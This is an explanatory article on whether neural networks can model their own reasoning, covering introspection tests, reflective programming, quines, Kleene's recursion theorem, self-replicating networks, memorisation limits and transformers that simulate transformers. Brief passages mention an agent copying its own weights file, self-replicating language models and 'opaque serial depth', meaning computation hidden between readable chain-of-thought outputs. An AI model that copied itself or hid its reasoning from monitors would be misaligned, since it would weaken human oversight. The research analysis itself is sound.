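# Whether a neural network can represent and reason about its own reasoning

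## What does it mean for a neural network to represent its own reasoning?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers rather than from rules that somebody wrote down. An automatic procedure called training gradually adjusts the numbers until the network does well on example data. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks. They solve hard mathematical problems, write software and converse about nearly everything, including themselves. It is a separate question whether such a network also contains a description of how it does these things and can reason with that description. Logicians and programming language designers worked on versions of this question decades before language models existed, and researchers now test it directly on the models.

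### One word through a network

A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the temporary numbers it computes while processing a particular input. A forward pass is one run of an input through all the network's layers, ending in one output.

Current language models use a design called the transformer. Suppose the input is the unfinished sentence "Mrs Okafor wrote to Mr Lund, and Mr Lund wrote back to Mrs", and the model has to supply the next word. Real models work on fragments of words, but this example uses whole words for simplicity. The network first turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector at each position is the start of the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its result to. Within the layers, components called attention heads copy information from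 some positions to others.

Transformers commonly learn to complete a sentence like this one with two attention heads. A head in an early layer copies a record of the previous word to each position, so the vector at "Okafor" also carries the information "preceded by Mrs". At the end of the sentence, a head in a later layer matches the final "Mrs" against those records and copies the name from the matching position. The last step of the forward pass turns the final vector into a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and "Okafor" gets the highest probability.

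To produce longer text, the program appends the chosen word to the input and runs another forward pass. This lets a model write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Because these steps become part of the input, later passes can build on them.

### Following a procedure and describing it

The two heads find the earlier place where the current word occurred and copy whatever came next. The network doesn't need to contain a description of this procedure to carry it out. If a user asks the model why it chose "Okafor", the model generates its answer in new forward passes, and it may answer that Mrs Okafor was the only woman in the sentence. That reason is sensible, but anyone who had read the sentence could give it without ever having looked inside a network.

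In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) distinguish first-order from second-order representations. A first-order representation stands for something in the task or the world, as the copied vector stands for a name, while a second-order representation stands for something about a first-order one, such as that the model guessed its answer. Introspection in the broad sense means forming a report about one's own state that depends causally and internally on that state. Singh and colleagues argue for a stricter sense, which requires both a second-order representation and privileged access, meaning the system has information about itself that an observer of its inputs and outputs could not use.

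The second condition does not follow from the first. A language model uses its internal states for everything it does, including tasks that nobody counts as introspection, such as classifying film reviews as friendly or hostile. Singh and colleagues also describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passes a threshold. The rule could detect tampering reliably, through a direct causal path, without monitoring anything in the relevant sense. Its reports could look exactly like those of a system that does monitor itself, so telling the two apart requires either a test on which they would behave differently or evidence about the network's internal organisation.

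This standard is demanding, and some philosophers would lower it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge a rival view, that people know their own minds largely by the same kind of inference they apply to other people. A language model could meet a standard based on that view much more easily.

### Reflection in programming languages

Reflective programs in computer science are a worked-out example of the stricter kind of self-representation. Besides using the values in its memory, as any program does, a reflective program can obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. In *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, Smith (1982) set out what this requires and built a language, 3-Lisp, that does it.

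Smith started from Lisp, an older language, and its interpreter, the program that runs other programs. Given the expression (+ 2 3), the interpreter returns 5. It responds only to the form of the symbols, not to the fact that "2" stands for the number two. Smith argued that a system can be made out of representations without having any access to them as representations.

In 3-Lisp, a program can at any moment call a reflective procedure, which receives descriptions of the program's environment and continuation, two things a program normally can't access. The environment records the current values of the program's names, and the continuation records what the program will do with the result of the present step. The procedure can inspect and change these descriptions, then resume the computation using the changed version. Because the procedure is itself a program, another reflective procedure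 can examine it, and so on to any depth. *3-lisp*, a short guide to the language, explains that a reflective function runs one level above the code that called it, in a conceptually infinite tower of interpreters that each run the one below. Smith showed that a finite machine can implement this tower.

The property that matters most for neural networks is causal connection, which means that information passes from the process to its description and the description in turn affects the process. Any general-purpose computer can run a model of itself, but even a perfectly accurate model may have no effect on the machine running it. Smith gives the example of a canoeist who falls into a river, works out that leaning downstream would have helped, and then capsizes in the same way again. This reflection is useless because it doesn't change what the canoeist does, and it would be equally useless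 if the canoeist could not remember what happened just before the spill.

Smith also listed other properties. Self-description depends on a theory. 3-Lisp describes itself in terms of environments, but a different account of the same language might not use them. A reflecting process describes the state it was in a moment earlier, because reflecting changes its state. It can never describe everything at once, because the reflecting procedure runs against a background of its own. The causal connection has to be part of the language's kernel, because programmers can't add it later by writing more programs.

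That last claim raises a difficulty for neural networks, because nobody designed such a connection into the transformer. If a model has one, training must have built it out of ordinary layers. Smith did allow that a system could be reflective at one level without being reflective at the level below. 3-Lisp ran on a PDP-10, a computer of the period, which did not become reflective as a result. Similarly, a model might examine and correct its own steps in a written chain of thought even if no single forward pass contained a description of itself.

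Smith did not regard 3-Lisp as fully reflective, because it cannot assert anything. A 3-Lisp program can set x to 3 and test whether x is 3, but it cannot state that x is 3. Language models, by contrast, can assert anything about themselves, but it is unclear whether those assertions have any connection to their internal computation.

### Four things a self-model could describe

A self-model is an internal representation that a system has of itself and can use. "Itself" could refer to different things, though, and the example of Mrs Okafor shows how much they differ.

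The most literal self-model would describe the network's own weights, down to individual values in a particular attention head. To reason with it, the network would have to work out from those values what it would do, or how its behaviour would change if one of them were different.

A description of the procedure is far shorter than the raw numbers (one sentence covered both heads) and supports conclusions that are hard to see in them. A system that represented its own rule as "copy whatever followed the earlier Mrs" could conclude that the rule is unreliable in a letter that mentions two married women, and could choose the name another way.

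Activations change with every input, so the network would have to form a new model of them each time. That model might represent the candidate answer "Okafor" as well ahead and "Lund" as a distant second. The network could reason with it by delaying its answer when the two candidates were nearly level. The threshold rule is always a possible alternative explanation, because a near tie can also make a network hesitate directly, without any representation of the tie.

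A system can also represent its dispositions, which are patterns in what it does, such as a tendency to repeat names from earlier in a text or to give way when a user objects. It reasons with this knowledge when it predicts its own answer in a new situation and plans around the prediction. People often know that they are bad with names without knowing why. An observer with enough transcripts could know the same kind of thing about a model, so accurate knowledge of dispositions is, by itself, rather weak evidence that a model has access to its own internal processes.

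### Does a predictor know about itself for free?

A network's parameters encode everything about how it makes its predictions, but even a good predictor may still lack the information it needs about itself. John_Maxwell (2019) discussed this possibility in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, part of an October 2019 exchange on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. John_Maxwell guessed that an imaginary machine that answers questions about the future would be a kind of dualist. Its model of the world might include an object called the Predict-O-Matic with a good record of predictions, but the machine would treat this object like any other. It would need special code to identify the object as itself.

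The commenter evhub disagreed, arguing that training tends to favour simple functions. If the data contain so much about the predictor that it has to form some model of itself, it holds the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes predictions and once in the part of its world model that describes that machinery. A simpler network would use the same machinery for both, which on this view amounts to having a self.

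John_Maxwell replied that a system does not understand something merely by being it. People are brains, but they still have to learn neuroscience by observation. The compression program zip gets no special advantage when compressing its own source code. Similarly, if some of the weights in one layer of a trained network were masked, the network would do terribly at predicting them from the layer's other weights, because nobody trained it for this task. evhub answered that a network may well not understand its weights, but it does understand its own predictive process, and therefore its output, so it has no reason to encode that process a second time. The two did not reach agreement.

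Each of them seems to be right, but about different content. The masked weights show that having weights doesn't help a network describe them. This is because a transformer's layers read the residual stream, and nothing writes the weights into that stream, so the network can detect them only through their effects on the activations. But evhub's argument does show that a network can predict its own answer by reusing the machinery that would produce it. The prediction will often be right, even if the network has no description of how the machinery works. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about later experiments, arguing that a model that simulated its own forward pass would have privileged access but still lack a second-order representation.

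The economy argument also assumes that something in the data makes a self-model useful. John_Maxwell observed that most datasets contain nothing about the network being trained. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, described a case where a self-model would help. If training scores the machine's predictions about the real world against what happens afterwards, the predictions can influence those events, and a version that accounts for its own influence will outperform one that does not. John_Maxwell thought this sounded more like reinforcement learning (training by reward) than like the design under discussion.

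### Self-reference and general ability

Many people once expected intelligence to depend on self-reference from the start. The best-known source of this idea is Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and its notion of a strange loop, which the science writer Horgan explains as something that does something to itself. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that he, like many readers, took the book to mean that such loops held the secret of intelligence. He argues that events have refuted this idea.

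AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that have clear enough standards, and nobody had to build self-reference into the networks, the hardware or the training. Aaronson doesn't count the instructions that tell a model its name and role as built-in self-reference, and treats the return of a model's output as input as mere feedback. The models talk about themselves better than most people could, and they learned to do so from the same training that taught them about plate tectonics. There is a precedent in computers, which engineers designed to be general-purpose and which could then run programs on their own code without any extra design.

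One commenter, The Many, objected that Hofstadter was trying to explain consciousness, which is different from intelligence. Cohen's review quotes a later preface to the book that supports this reading. In it, Hofstadter describes the book as an attempt to say how a self can come out of matter that has none. Aaronson leaves consciousness open, so the objection does little to weaken the argument.

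A comment by Alexis Hunt bears more directly on self-representation. Hunt takes the relevant kind of self-reference to be the ability to reason about one's own cognitive processes. It is hard to tell whether the models have this ability, because they can easily confabulate, that is, make up a plausible account. Hunt once asked a model why it had used a Russian word in a reply. The model attributed the word to a known kind of glitch that happens in multilingual models when two words lie close together in the internal vector space. The explanation may be true, but the model could have taken it from published descriptions of such systems. Hunt wondered whether a person who explains a mistake as a Freudian slip is doing anything different, and psychologists have found that people often confabulate reasons for what they do.

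Aaronson makes a strong case that nobody needed to engineer self-reference, but it shows much less about self-representation. A model can write well about transformers because its training text discussed them, much as a physician can lecture on the liver without sensing one. Smith judged it insufficient for a computer to run a program on its own code, since the machine may carry on unaffected by anything the program finds. Hunt accepts Aaronson's main conclusion and expects any deeper introspection to emerge in the same unplanned way. That is possible, but fluent talk is not evidence that it has happened.

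### What a working self-model requires

To reason about its own reasoning, a network would need room for a description of itself. Quines, which are programs that print their own source code, show that a description can fit inside the thing it describes, but a network also needs space for its other work. Consulting the description takes computing steps, and a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. John_Maxwell noticed that a machine that predicts its own next prediction by full simulation has to simulate a machine doing the same, without end, unless it uses a coarser model of itself.

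Consistency is another difficulty, because a prediction about oneself can change the behaviour it predicts. This problem is related to Gödel's theorems about what formal systems can prove about themselves. Training also has to supply some pressure towards a self-model, or at least make one easy to learn. The computation that would use the information needs access to it, which the network with the masked weights lacked. Finally, the system has to act on what it represents, unlike the canoeist who understands the spill perfectly but capsizes again.

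## Can a network contain a full description of itself?

The regress objection is an old argument that nothing can contain a complete model of itself. If a floor plan on an office wall showed everything in the office, it would have to show itself. That smaller plan would have to show a still smaller one, and the series would never end. A complete self-model inside a network would likewise have to include a model of the self-model, then a model of that model, and so on.

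The objection can also be based on size, without an infinite series. If a system uses its own parts to store a list of all its parts, and each entry takes up one part, the list fills the whole system and leaves no parts to read the list or do other work.

A system can store less than the full description of itself and work out the rest when needed. Both forms leave out this possibility, because in them the description is already complete and stored inside the thing it describes.

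### A program that prints itself

A quine has to print its own source code exactly and without any input, so opening its own file and printing the contents doesn't count. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, give this example in the language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

The first line stores a text template in s. In the template, %r marks a gap that Python will fill with quoted text, \n stands for a line break, and %% produces a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap in s with s itself and prints the result.

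When the program runs, Python writes out the template, starting with "s = ". At the gap, it inserts the whole text of s in quotation marks, which completes the first line. After the line break, it writes print(s%s), with one percent sign where the template has two. The output matches the program character for character.

The text in s describes the whole program except s itself, where it leaves a gap. The same text fills that gap, so the program needs no second description. The program uses the text both as a template of instructions and as a row of characters to copy into the gap. Similarly, the office could draw a floor plan with a blank rectangle marked "a copy of this sheet hangs here", and anyone with a photocopier could then complete the picture to any depth.

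This also answers the objection about size. The text between the quotation marks takes up 19 of the program's 35 characters (not counting the line break), and the program computes everything else.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

Every general-purpose programming language has quines, so they don't depend on Python's formatting rules. This follows from a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, which also implies that a program can do anything with its own code that it could do with another program's. In *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, Moschovakis (2010) discusses eighteen results that rely on the theorem and notes that the original proof is two lines long.

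Give every program a number, for instance by reading its text as one very long number. Write $\{e\}(x)$ for the output of program number $e$ on input $x$, if it ever produces one. The proof needs one tool, the s-m-n theorem, which states that a computable function $S$ can build one of a program's inputs into the program. If program $e$ takes two inputs, then $S(e,y)$ is the number of a program that has $y$ built in and needs only $x$:

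$$\{S(e,y)\}(x)=\{e\}(y,x)$$

For example, if a program computes tax from a rate and an income, fixing the rate at 20 per cent gives a program that takes only the income as input.

Now take any computable function $f(p,x)$ of a program number $p$ and an input $x$. Kleene's second recursion theorem states that there is a program $z$ such that, for every $x$,

$$\{z\}(x)=f(z,x)$$

In other words, $z$ behaves as if somebody had handed it its own number along with the input. To prove this, consider the function $f(S(t,t),x)$. It is computable because $f$ and $S$ are, so some program $e$ computes it, which means that $\{e\}(t,x)=f(S(t,t),x)$. Let $z=S(e,e)$. Then

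$$\{z\}(x)=\{S(e,e)\}(x)=\{e\}(e,x)=f(S(e,e),x)=f(z,x)$$

The expression $S(t,t)$ builds a program's own number into the program, much as the Python quine puts s into the gap in s. If $f$ returns $p$, the program $z$ outputs its own number and is a quine. With a different $f$, $z$ could count its own characters, search itself for a certain instruction or simulate itself.

The regress objection therefore fails logically. The theorem does not guarantee that $z$ ever stops, and $z$ cannot stop for some choices of $f$, such as one that requires $z$ to return something other than its own output. The theorem also applies to programs with unlimited memory and time. A single forward pass has neither, so whether a network can contain a full description of itself is partly a question of engineering.

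### Von Neumann's replicator

In the 1940s, before biologists had discovered DNA's role in heredity, the mathematician John von Neumann arrived at much the same arrangement while studying how a machine could build a copy of itself. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) explains that such a machine must use a description of itself twice. It interprets the description to build its offspring, then copies the description into the offspring so that the offspring can reproduce too.

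Chang and Lipson list three components that von Neumann considered necessary, none of which can replicate by itself: a description of the replicator, a mechanism that copies descriptions, and a mechanism that embeds the copier in the replicator. Cells follow this scheme, using their DNA to make proteins and copying it when they divide. The machinery that copies DNA works the same way whatever the DNA codes for, so it doesn't need to interpret the description.

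### Asking a network for its weights

The Python quine works because Python can treat the same text as instructions or as data. A network's weights serve only as instructions, since no step of a forward pass reads them out as numbers. Chang and Lipson still set out to train a network to output its own weights.

Chang and Lipson's first obstacle was the size of the output. A layer with A inputs and B outputs has A × B weights, one for every pair. If A is greater than 1, this is more than B, so the last layer can't output even its own weights at once, let alone those of the other layers. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, for example, it has 1,000 weights but can output only ten numbers at once. Real networks can also have far more parameters than outputs. Two image generators they examined used 12 million and 1 million parameters to draw images of 784 pixels.

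The solution was to have the network predict one weight at a time. It takes the position of a weight as input and outputs a single number, its prediction of that weight. Going through all the positions produces a complete list of predicted weights.

Chang and Lipson represented each weight's position as a vector with one entry for each weight, all zeros except for a 1 at that position. They avoided using a single number because a network's output changes only gradually as an input number changes, whereas neighbouring weights can be very different. But a layer that reads such a long vector has more weights than the vector has entries, so the problem with the output recurred at the input. They filled this layer with random numbers, which they never trained and did not ask the network to reproduce. By the sizes they give, the layer holds about two million numbers, a hundred times as many as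 the network had to predict. A short program could regenerate these numbers, so they contain little information, but the claim that the network outputs its own weights is true only if they are excluded.

Training minimised the self-replication loss, which adds up the squared errors over all positions:

$$L_{SR}=\sum_{c}\left(f_\Theta(c)-\Theta_c\right)^2$$

Here $\Theta$ is the full list of trained weights, $\Theta_c$ is the weight at position $c$, and $f_\Theta(c)$ is the network's prediction of that weight. A perfect quine has a loss of zero. Training is difficult because $\Theta$ determines both the predictions and the correct answers, so every adjustment that improves the predictions also changes the numbers to predict. In ordinary training, the correct answers are fixed.

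The network had 20,100 parameters and started with a loss of 90.16. After 100 passes through the list, the best standard training method had reduced the loss to 32.10 and the typical error per weight from 0.067 to 0.040. Chang and Lipson conceded that this was hardly a replica. They did much better with a method they called regeneration. They replaced every weight with the network's own prediction of it, trained for one pass, and repeated the cycle. After ten rounds the loss was 0.86 and the typical error 0.0065.

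Regeneration searches for a fixed point, a set of weights that doesn't change when the network's predictions replace it. One trivial fixed point is a network whose weights are all zero, because it correctly predicts zero for every weight. Regeneration without any training in between quickly reached this solution. Even with training, regeneration tended to shrink the weights, which lowers the loss simply because errors are smaller when the weights are small. Chang and Lipson still judged their best solution to be genuine, since its weights were about as large as those of a normal network.

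They also trained a slightly larger network to recognise handwritten digits while predicting its own weights. It classified 90.41 per cent of the test images correctly, against 96.33 per cent for an identical network trained only on the digits. Its self-replication improved for a few passes, then got steadily worse because training favoured the digit task. Some conflict is to be expected, because the loss sets one condition for every trained weight, and a network that met all of them exactly would probably have little freedom left to do anything else.

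### Later self-replicating networks

Imperfect copies cause problems when they are used to make further copies. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Chang and Lipson's networks lost the ability to do their other task after some generations. In 2021 Randazzo and colleagues trained networks whose offspring stayed close to the original even when the parent's weights were slightly off. Copying part of the weights exactly to the offspring helped.

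Other replicators are far more accurate, but they have an easier task. *Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators* (Illium, Zorn and colleagues, 2022) reports that Gabor and colleagues trained networks to reproduce their non-zero weights to within 0.0000001. These networks receive each weight's value as well as its position, so they only need to learn to output the value unchanged. Chang and Lipson's network had to produce the value without receiving it as an input.

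Illium and colleagues then built a larger network with a small self-replicating network in place of each weight. The larger network learned to add two numbers while the small networks learned to copy themselves. When the task was digit classification, some of the small networks specialised in self-replication, and removing them hardly affected the accuracy.

Pedersen and colleagues used an outside procedure to copy a parent network exactly, rather than training it to output its own weights. The parent then generates random changes to add to the copy. They avoided the output problem with the familiar method of a fixed random output layer, which the parent doesn't have to generate. Populations of these networks learned to balance a pole on a cart, and recovered within a few generations when the experimenters swapped the left and right controls.

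A network could also output a recipe for making itself. Schmidgall (2021), in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, objected that neural quines depend on training and copying machinery they don't produce. Schmidgall instead trained a network to write out the program that builds and trains it. Hintze has done this with small transformers. The 1,791-byte program produces a network of 1,185,409 parameters, more than 600 per byte. The new network memorizes the program's text, then writes it out to start the next generation. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 out of 20 offspring programs were exact copies, and the rest contained fatal errors.

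Such a recipe doesn't list the weights, and two runs of it give different weights because training starts from random numbers. If the recipe also fixed those numbers and every later random choice, it would determine all the weights exactly, so a few kilobytes could completely describe a million weights. This doesn't carry over to real language models, whose recipes have to include the training text. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the recipe is much longer than the weights, because the model has 0.6 billion parameters and learned from about 36 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), or roughly 60,000 per parameter.

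### How much a network can memorise

A language model might still store its weights the way it stores telephone numbers, by memorising them. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can memorise. They trained small transformers on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The better the model's predictions, the fewer bits a compression program needs to store the strings, and the number of bits saved measures how much information the model holds. As the sets of strings grew, this total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

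Consider a model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each:

- The weights take up 8 billion × 16 = 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes.
- The model can memorise about 8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.

The model can memorise less than a quarter of its own weights, even if it memorises nothing else. More precise weights would reduce that fraction. When Morris and colleagues went from 16 to 32 bits per parameter, the average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, while the number of bits to memorise doubled.

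The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, so applying it to 8 billion is a long extrapolation. It is also a lower bound, because a better training method might fit in more. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier studies stopped training too soon and tuned it too little. With up to 40,000 repetitions of each fact, they found that the width a transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. However, their largest set had 49,920 facts, and the table that holds a vector for each word in the vocabulary grew with the number of facts, so the total number of parameters grew much faster than the width. No training method can store more information in the weights than they have bits. At 16 bits per parameter, an exact copy of the patternless weights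 of another network of the same size would use every bit.

These limits apply to arbitrary data, meaning data chosen without regard to the network that has to memorise them. A network's own weights are different, because training can produce weights that are easy to predict. The all-zero network reproduces its weights without storing anything about them, and Chang and Lipson's best network shows that less trivial solutions exist, at least approximately. The calculation therefore doesn't refute neural quines, but it makes it very implausible that an ordinary language model, whose weights are full of miscellaneous knowledge about the world, also contains an exact list of those weights.

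A less exact self-model needs less room. Morris and colleagues mention that engineers have compressed language models to fewer than 2 bits per parameter without losing much of their usefulness. At 2 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model shrinks to 16 billion bits, which would in theory fit into its own memory but take up more than half of it. Basareh and colleagues found that transformers needed less capacity when some facts followed from others, for example when a relation always held in both directions. A self-model could use any such regularities in the network to save more space. A description of the procedure is smaller still, like the single sentence that covered both attention heads in the example of Mrs Okafor. The regress doesn't threaten this kind of self-model either, because it can leave things out and still be useful, just as a floor plan helps people find their way without showing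 what hangs on the walls.

### What a copy of the weights leaves out

Chang and Lipson seem too generous in suggesting that self-replication involves a degree of introspection and self-awareness. A language model agent with access to the computer it runs on might copy its weights file with a single command, but this would give it no new information about itself. Reproducing the weights without reading the file is harder, but the result is the same list of numbers. As Schmidgall notes, a network's structure and parameters are not enough to understand what it does.

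Hintze's experiments show that a network can copy a text without being able to answer questions about its contents. One of the programs contained 100 facts written as questions and answers, such as the capital of France. A network trained only to reproduce the program copied all 100 lines correctly but couldn't answer any of the questions. It answered them only after Hintze added separate training for question answering. In another lineage, where selection rewarded copying that was accurate and used few resources, the networks lost their attention layer. They didn't need it because a table of which character belongs at which position is enough to copy a text.

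The same gap appeared in a real language model. Hintze fine-tuned the small Qwen3 model to write out a program that trains a new network on text sampled from its parent. The new network soon reproduced the program almost perfectly, but on tests of knowledge and ability, it beat random guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did.

A complete list of weights determines everything the network will do. But getting "Okafor" from those numbers requires running the computation they specify, and finding the rule that the two heads follow requires analysing that computation.

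## Can a network run a model of its own inference while it is running?

In 1936, Alan Turing described a universal machine, which takes a description of any other machine, along with that machine's input, and produces the same output that machine would. A universal machine has a description too, so it can simulate itself. The simulation runs more slowly than the machine itself, but Turing's machine has unlimited time.

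A network can use a simulation of itself only if the simulation fits into the fixed number of layers in a forward pass, runs alongside the network's other work, and finishes early enough to affect the output.

### A fixed transformer that imitates other transformers

*Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) describes a counterpart to Turing's machine, a simulator that can imitate any transformer with a given number of layers $L$, attention heads per layer $H$, input width $d_{in}$ and head width $d$. The input width is the length of the vector at each position in the text, and the head width is the length of the shorter vectors that a head compares to determine which positions to copy from.

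The simulator has as many layers and heads as its target but uses longer vectors, of width $m$. Its first step multiplies each input vector by a matrix $E$, called the embedding. To imitate a different target, one changes $E$ and leaves every other number in the simulator alone. The simulator $U$ is universal for the class if every target $T$ has an embedding $E$ such that

$$U(X,E)=T(X)$$

for every input $X$ of any length. $E$ acts as the program, and the rest of the network acts as the computer that runs it.

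The basic result leaves out MLP layers, the blocks of simpler neurons that alternate with attention in language models. Without them, each head does only two things. It mixes the vectors from different positions, in proportions called the attention pattern, and it multiplies them by a matrix of weights. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. All the weight matrices along one route through the network, such as head 2 in the first layer followed by head 1 in the second, therefore combine into a single matrix, which one can calculate before any input arrives. The target's output is a sum over all routes:

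$$T(X)=\sum_{(h_1,\dots,h_L)}A^{L,h_L}\cdots A^{1,h_1}\,X\,M_{h_1\dots h_L}$$

Here $A^{l,h}$ is the attention pattern of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $M$ is the combined weight matrix for the route.

Liu and colleagues store these combined matrices in $E$, arranged as a tree. Each branch point represents a partial route and holds what the next layer's heads need to compute their attention patterns. Each leaf represents a complete route and holds its matrix $M$. The simulator's fixed matrices, which contain only zeros and ones, select parts of the tree. For instance, head 2 in the first layer keeps the blocks for routes that start with head 2 and sets the rest to zero. Because the first layer's attention patterns are correct, the second layer has what it needs to compute its own correctly, and so on through the layers. The simulator then adds up the leaves.

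A sufficient width for the simulator is

$$m=\begin{cases}(L+1)\max\{2d,\,d_{in}\} & \text{if } H=1\\[4pt] \dfrac{2H(H^L-1)}{H-1}\,d+H^L d_{in} & \text{if } H>1\end{cases}$$

Take a target with 4 layers, where the head width and the input width are both 64:

- With one head per layer, the simulator needs a width of 5 × 128 = 640, ten times that of the target.
- With two heads, the tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 branch points of width 256 and 16 leaves of width 64. This makes 3,840 + 1,024 = 4,864, or 76 times the target's width.

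These widths are enough, but they aren't the minimum. A variant of the construction manages the case with one head in 576.

Liu and colleagues extend the result to residual connections and to the gated MLPs that many language models use, but the bound on the width then includes the factor $(2Hr)^L$, where $r$ is the number of neurons in each MLP. With 4 layers, one head and 256 neurons, this factor alone is about 69 billion. The proof fails for standard layer normalisation, which rescales each vector by its average and spread, because both change when the vector is longer.

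With probability 1, random numbers work just as well as the zeros and ones if the simulator is wide enough and has the right embedding. The ability to simulate other transformers therefore doesn't indicate any special internal organisation. Almost any sufficiently wide network of this type has it, and all the information about the target is in $E$.

### The cost of simulating a copy

The width grows so quickly because the number of routes is $H^L$. Liu and colleagues prove that any simulator that reproduces the target's attention patterns needs a width of at least $H^{L/2}$, even if each of the target's vectors is a single number and the simulator is given all the correct attention patterns. For a model with 32 heads and 32 layers, that is $32^{16}$, or about $10^{24}$. Real models of this shape have vectors a few thousand numbers long.

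The lower bound doesn't exclude a simulator that gets the right output without matching the attention patterns. It assumes that the simulator has as many layers as the target, so using several layers to simulate each layer of the target might still help. It also applies to simulators that can imitate every member of a class exactly, whereas a self-model has only one target and can tolerate some errors. Liu and colleagues mention a brute-force alternative, in which a transformer simulates a Turing machine that runs ordinary neural network software, but nobody has shown that this would be efficient.

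In this construction, the simulator is always wider than its target, so it can't simulate itself at full size. The simulator of width 640 could simulate networks of width 64. Simulating a network of width 640 with the same number of layers and heads as the simulator would require a width of 3,200, and simulating networks of that width would require 16,000.

Even a simulator of the right size would need its own weights in a usable form. In the example with two heads, $E$ contains 64 × 4,864 = 311,296 numbers, although the target has only 131,072 weights. Somebody who knows the target's weights has to calculate and install these numbers before the simulator runs. Unlike a quine, an ordinary transformer contains no description of itself that it could put into its embedding.

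Dutta, Chakrabarty and colleagues stay closer to Turing's arrangement in *On the Existence of Universal Simulators of Attention* (2026). Their simulator receives the target's weight matrices as input, along with the data the target would have processed. They wrote it in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The simulator breaks attention into elementary steps, such as transposing a matrix, which takes two layers, and multiplying two matrices, which takes three layers and a number of heads proportional to the number of entries in the product. A single layer of attention involves several of these multiplications.

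Unlike Liu and colleagues' simulator, this one can read a description at run time. But it needs many more layers than the single attention layer it imitates, so it isn't a member of the class it simulates either. It also has to be larger for longer inputs.

Neither result proves that full self-simulation within a forward pass is impossible, but timing is another obstacle. A simulation that takes as many layers as the original computation finishes at the same time, too late to influence it. If the network could get the same result in fewer layers, it wouldn't have needed the longer computation.

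### Smaller models and more steps

A self-model can take much less computation if it is coarser than the network. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, a target with two heads needs a simulator of width 1,024 if it has two layers and 4,864 if it has four. An even coarser self-model could represent only a rule such as "copy whatever followed the earlier Mrs". But a coarse model works best on ordinary inputs and will tend to fail on unusual ones, where the details it omits matter. Those may be the cases where a prediction would be most useful.

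The network could also take more steps by writing a chain of thought, which adds a forward pass for every token. A model that could read its own weights could in principle work through the simulation this way, but very slowly. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token. If it wrote one token per multiplication, at 100 tokens a second, it would need about two and a half years to predict one token of its own output.

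A looped network sends its activations through the same layers several times before it produces an output, which adds steps without adding text. Ge and Liao (2026), in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, call this treating depth as time. They review a looped model with only 27 million parameters that learned from about 1,000 examples to solve very hard Sudoku puzzles, on which models using a chain of thought failed entirely. Later versions needed 7 million parameters. One of these models performed substantially worse when the loop lost access to its starting state, presumably because the computation drifted away from the original problem. A long hidden simulation might have the same difficulty. Ge and Liao leave open how well the approach works for language and in much larger models.

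Liu and colleagues also built a looped simulator, which uses the same matrices in every layer, but it needs just as wide an embedding. Any reduction in width would have to come from looping more times than the target has layers, a case their theorems don't cover.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated how much sequential computation a model can do between one readable output and the next. They counted the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Operations that can happen at the same time don't lengthen the chain. In a toy network with two hidden layers of four neurons, the chain is at most 9 operations long. For the Gemma 3 language models, the upper bound ranges from 4,490 operations in the smallest to 11,662 in the largest.

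One step of reasoning can take many elementary operations, and a model with a depth of 11,662 can't simulate another computation of the same depth and then use the result. Other designs allow more depth. DiffusionGemma writes by repeatedly revising a whole block of text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at up to 608,016 operations, 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model, assuming people can't interpret the intermediate states. If they can, the ratio falls to 1.1. The 608,016 figure also assumes 48 rounds of revision, but the model typically stops after 12 to 16.

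### Running the real network on an imagined input

A network can use its ordinary components to process a hypothetical case instead of simulating a copy of itself. Suppose a user quotes the unfinished sentence about Mrs Okafor and Mr Lund and asks whether the model's next word would begin with a vowel. Because the quoted sentence is part of the input, the two attention heads process it much as they would if the model had to complete it. At the final "Mrs", they write a representation of "Okafor" into the residual stream. Later heads can copy this representation to the end of the question, where the remaining layers work out that the name begins with a vowel.

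As evhub argued about the Predict-O-Matic, a network that reuses its own machinery doesn't need a second copy of it. It also doesn't need wider vectors. The prediction stays up to date because further training that changes the two heads changes both the imagined answer and the real one, whereas a separate self-model would have to learn about the change.

Reuse takes up layers, since the imagined answer has to be ready while enough layers remain to use it. Research on chains of facts has found the same constraint. *Opening the Black Box*, a 2026 survey, describes experiments in which many failures occurred because a model retrieved the first fact too late. It also reports that feeding the later activations back into earlier layers corrected some of these errors.

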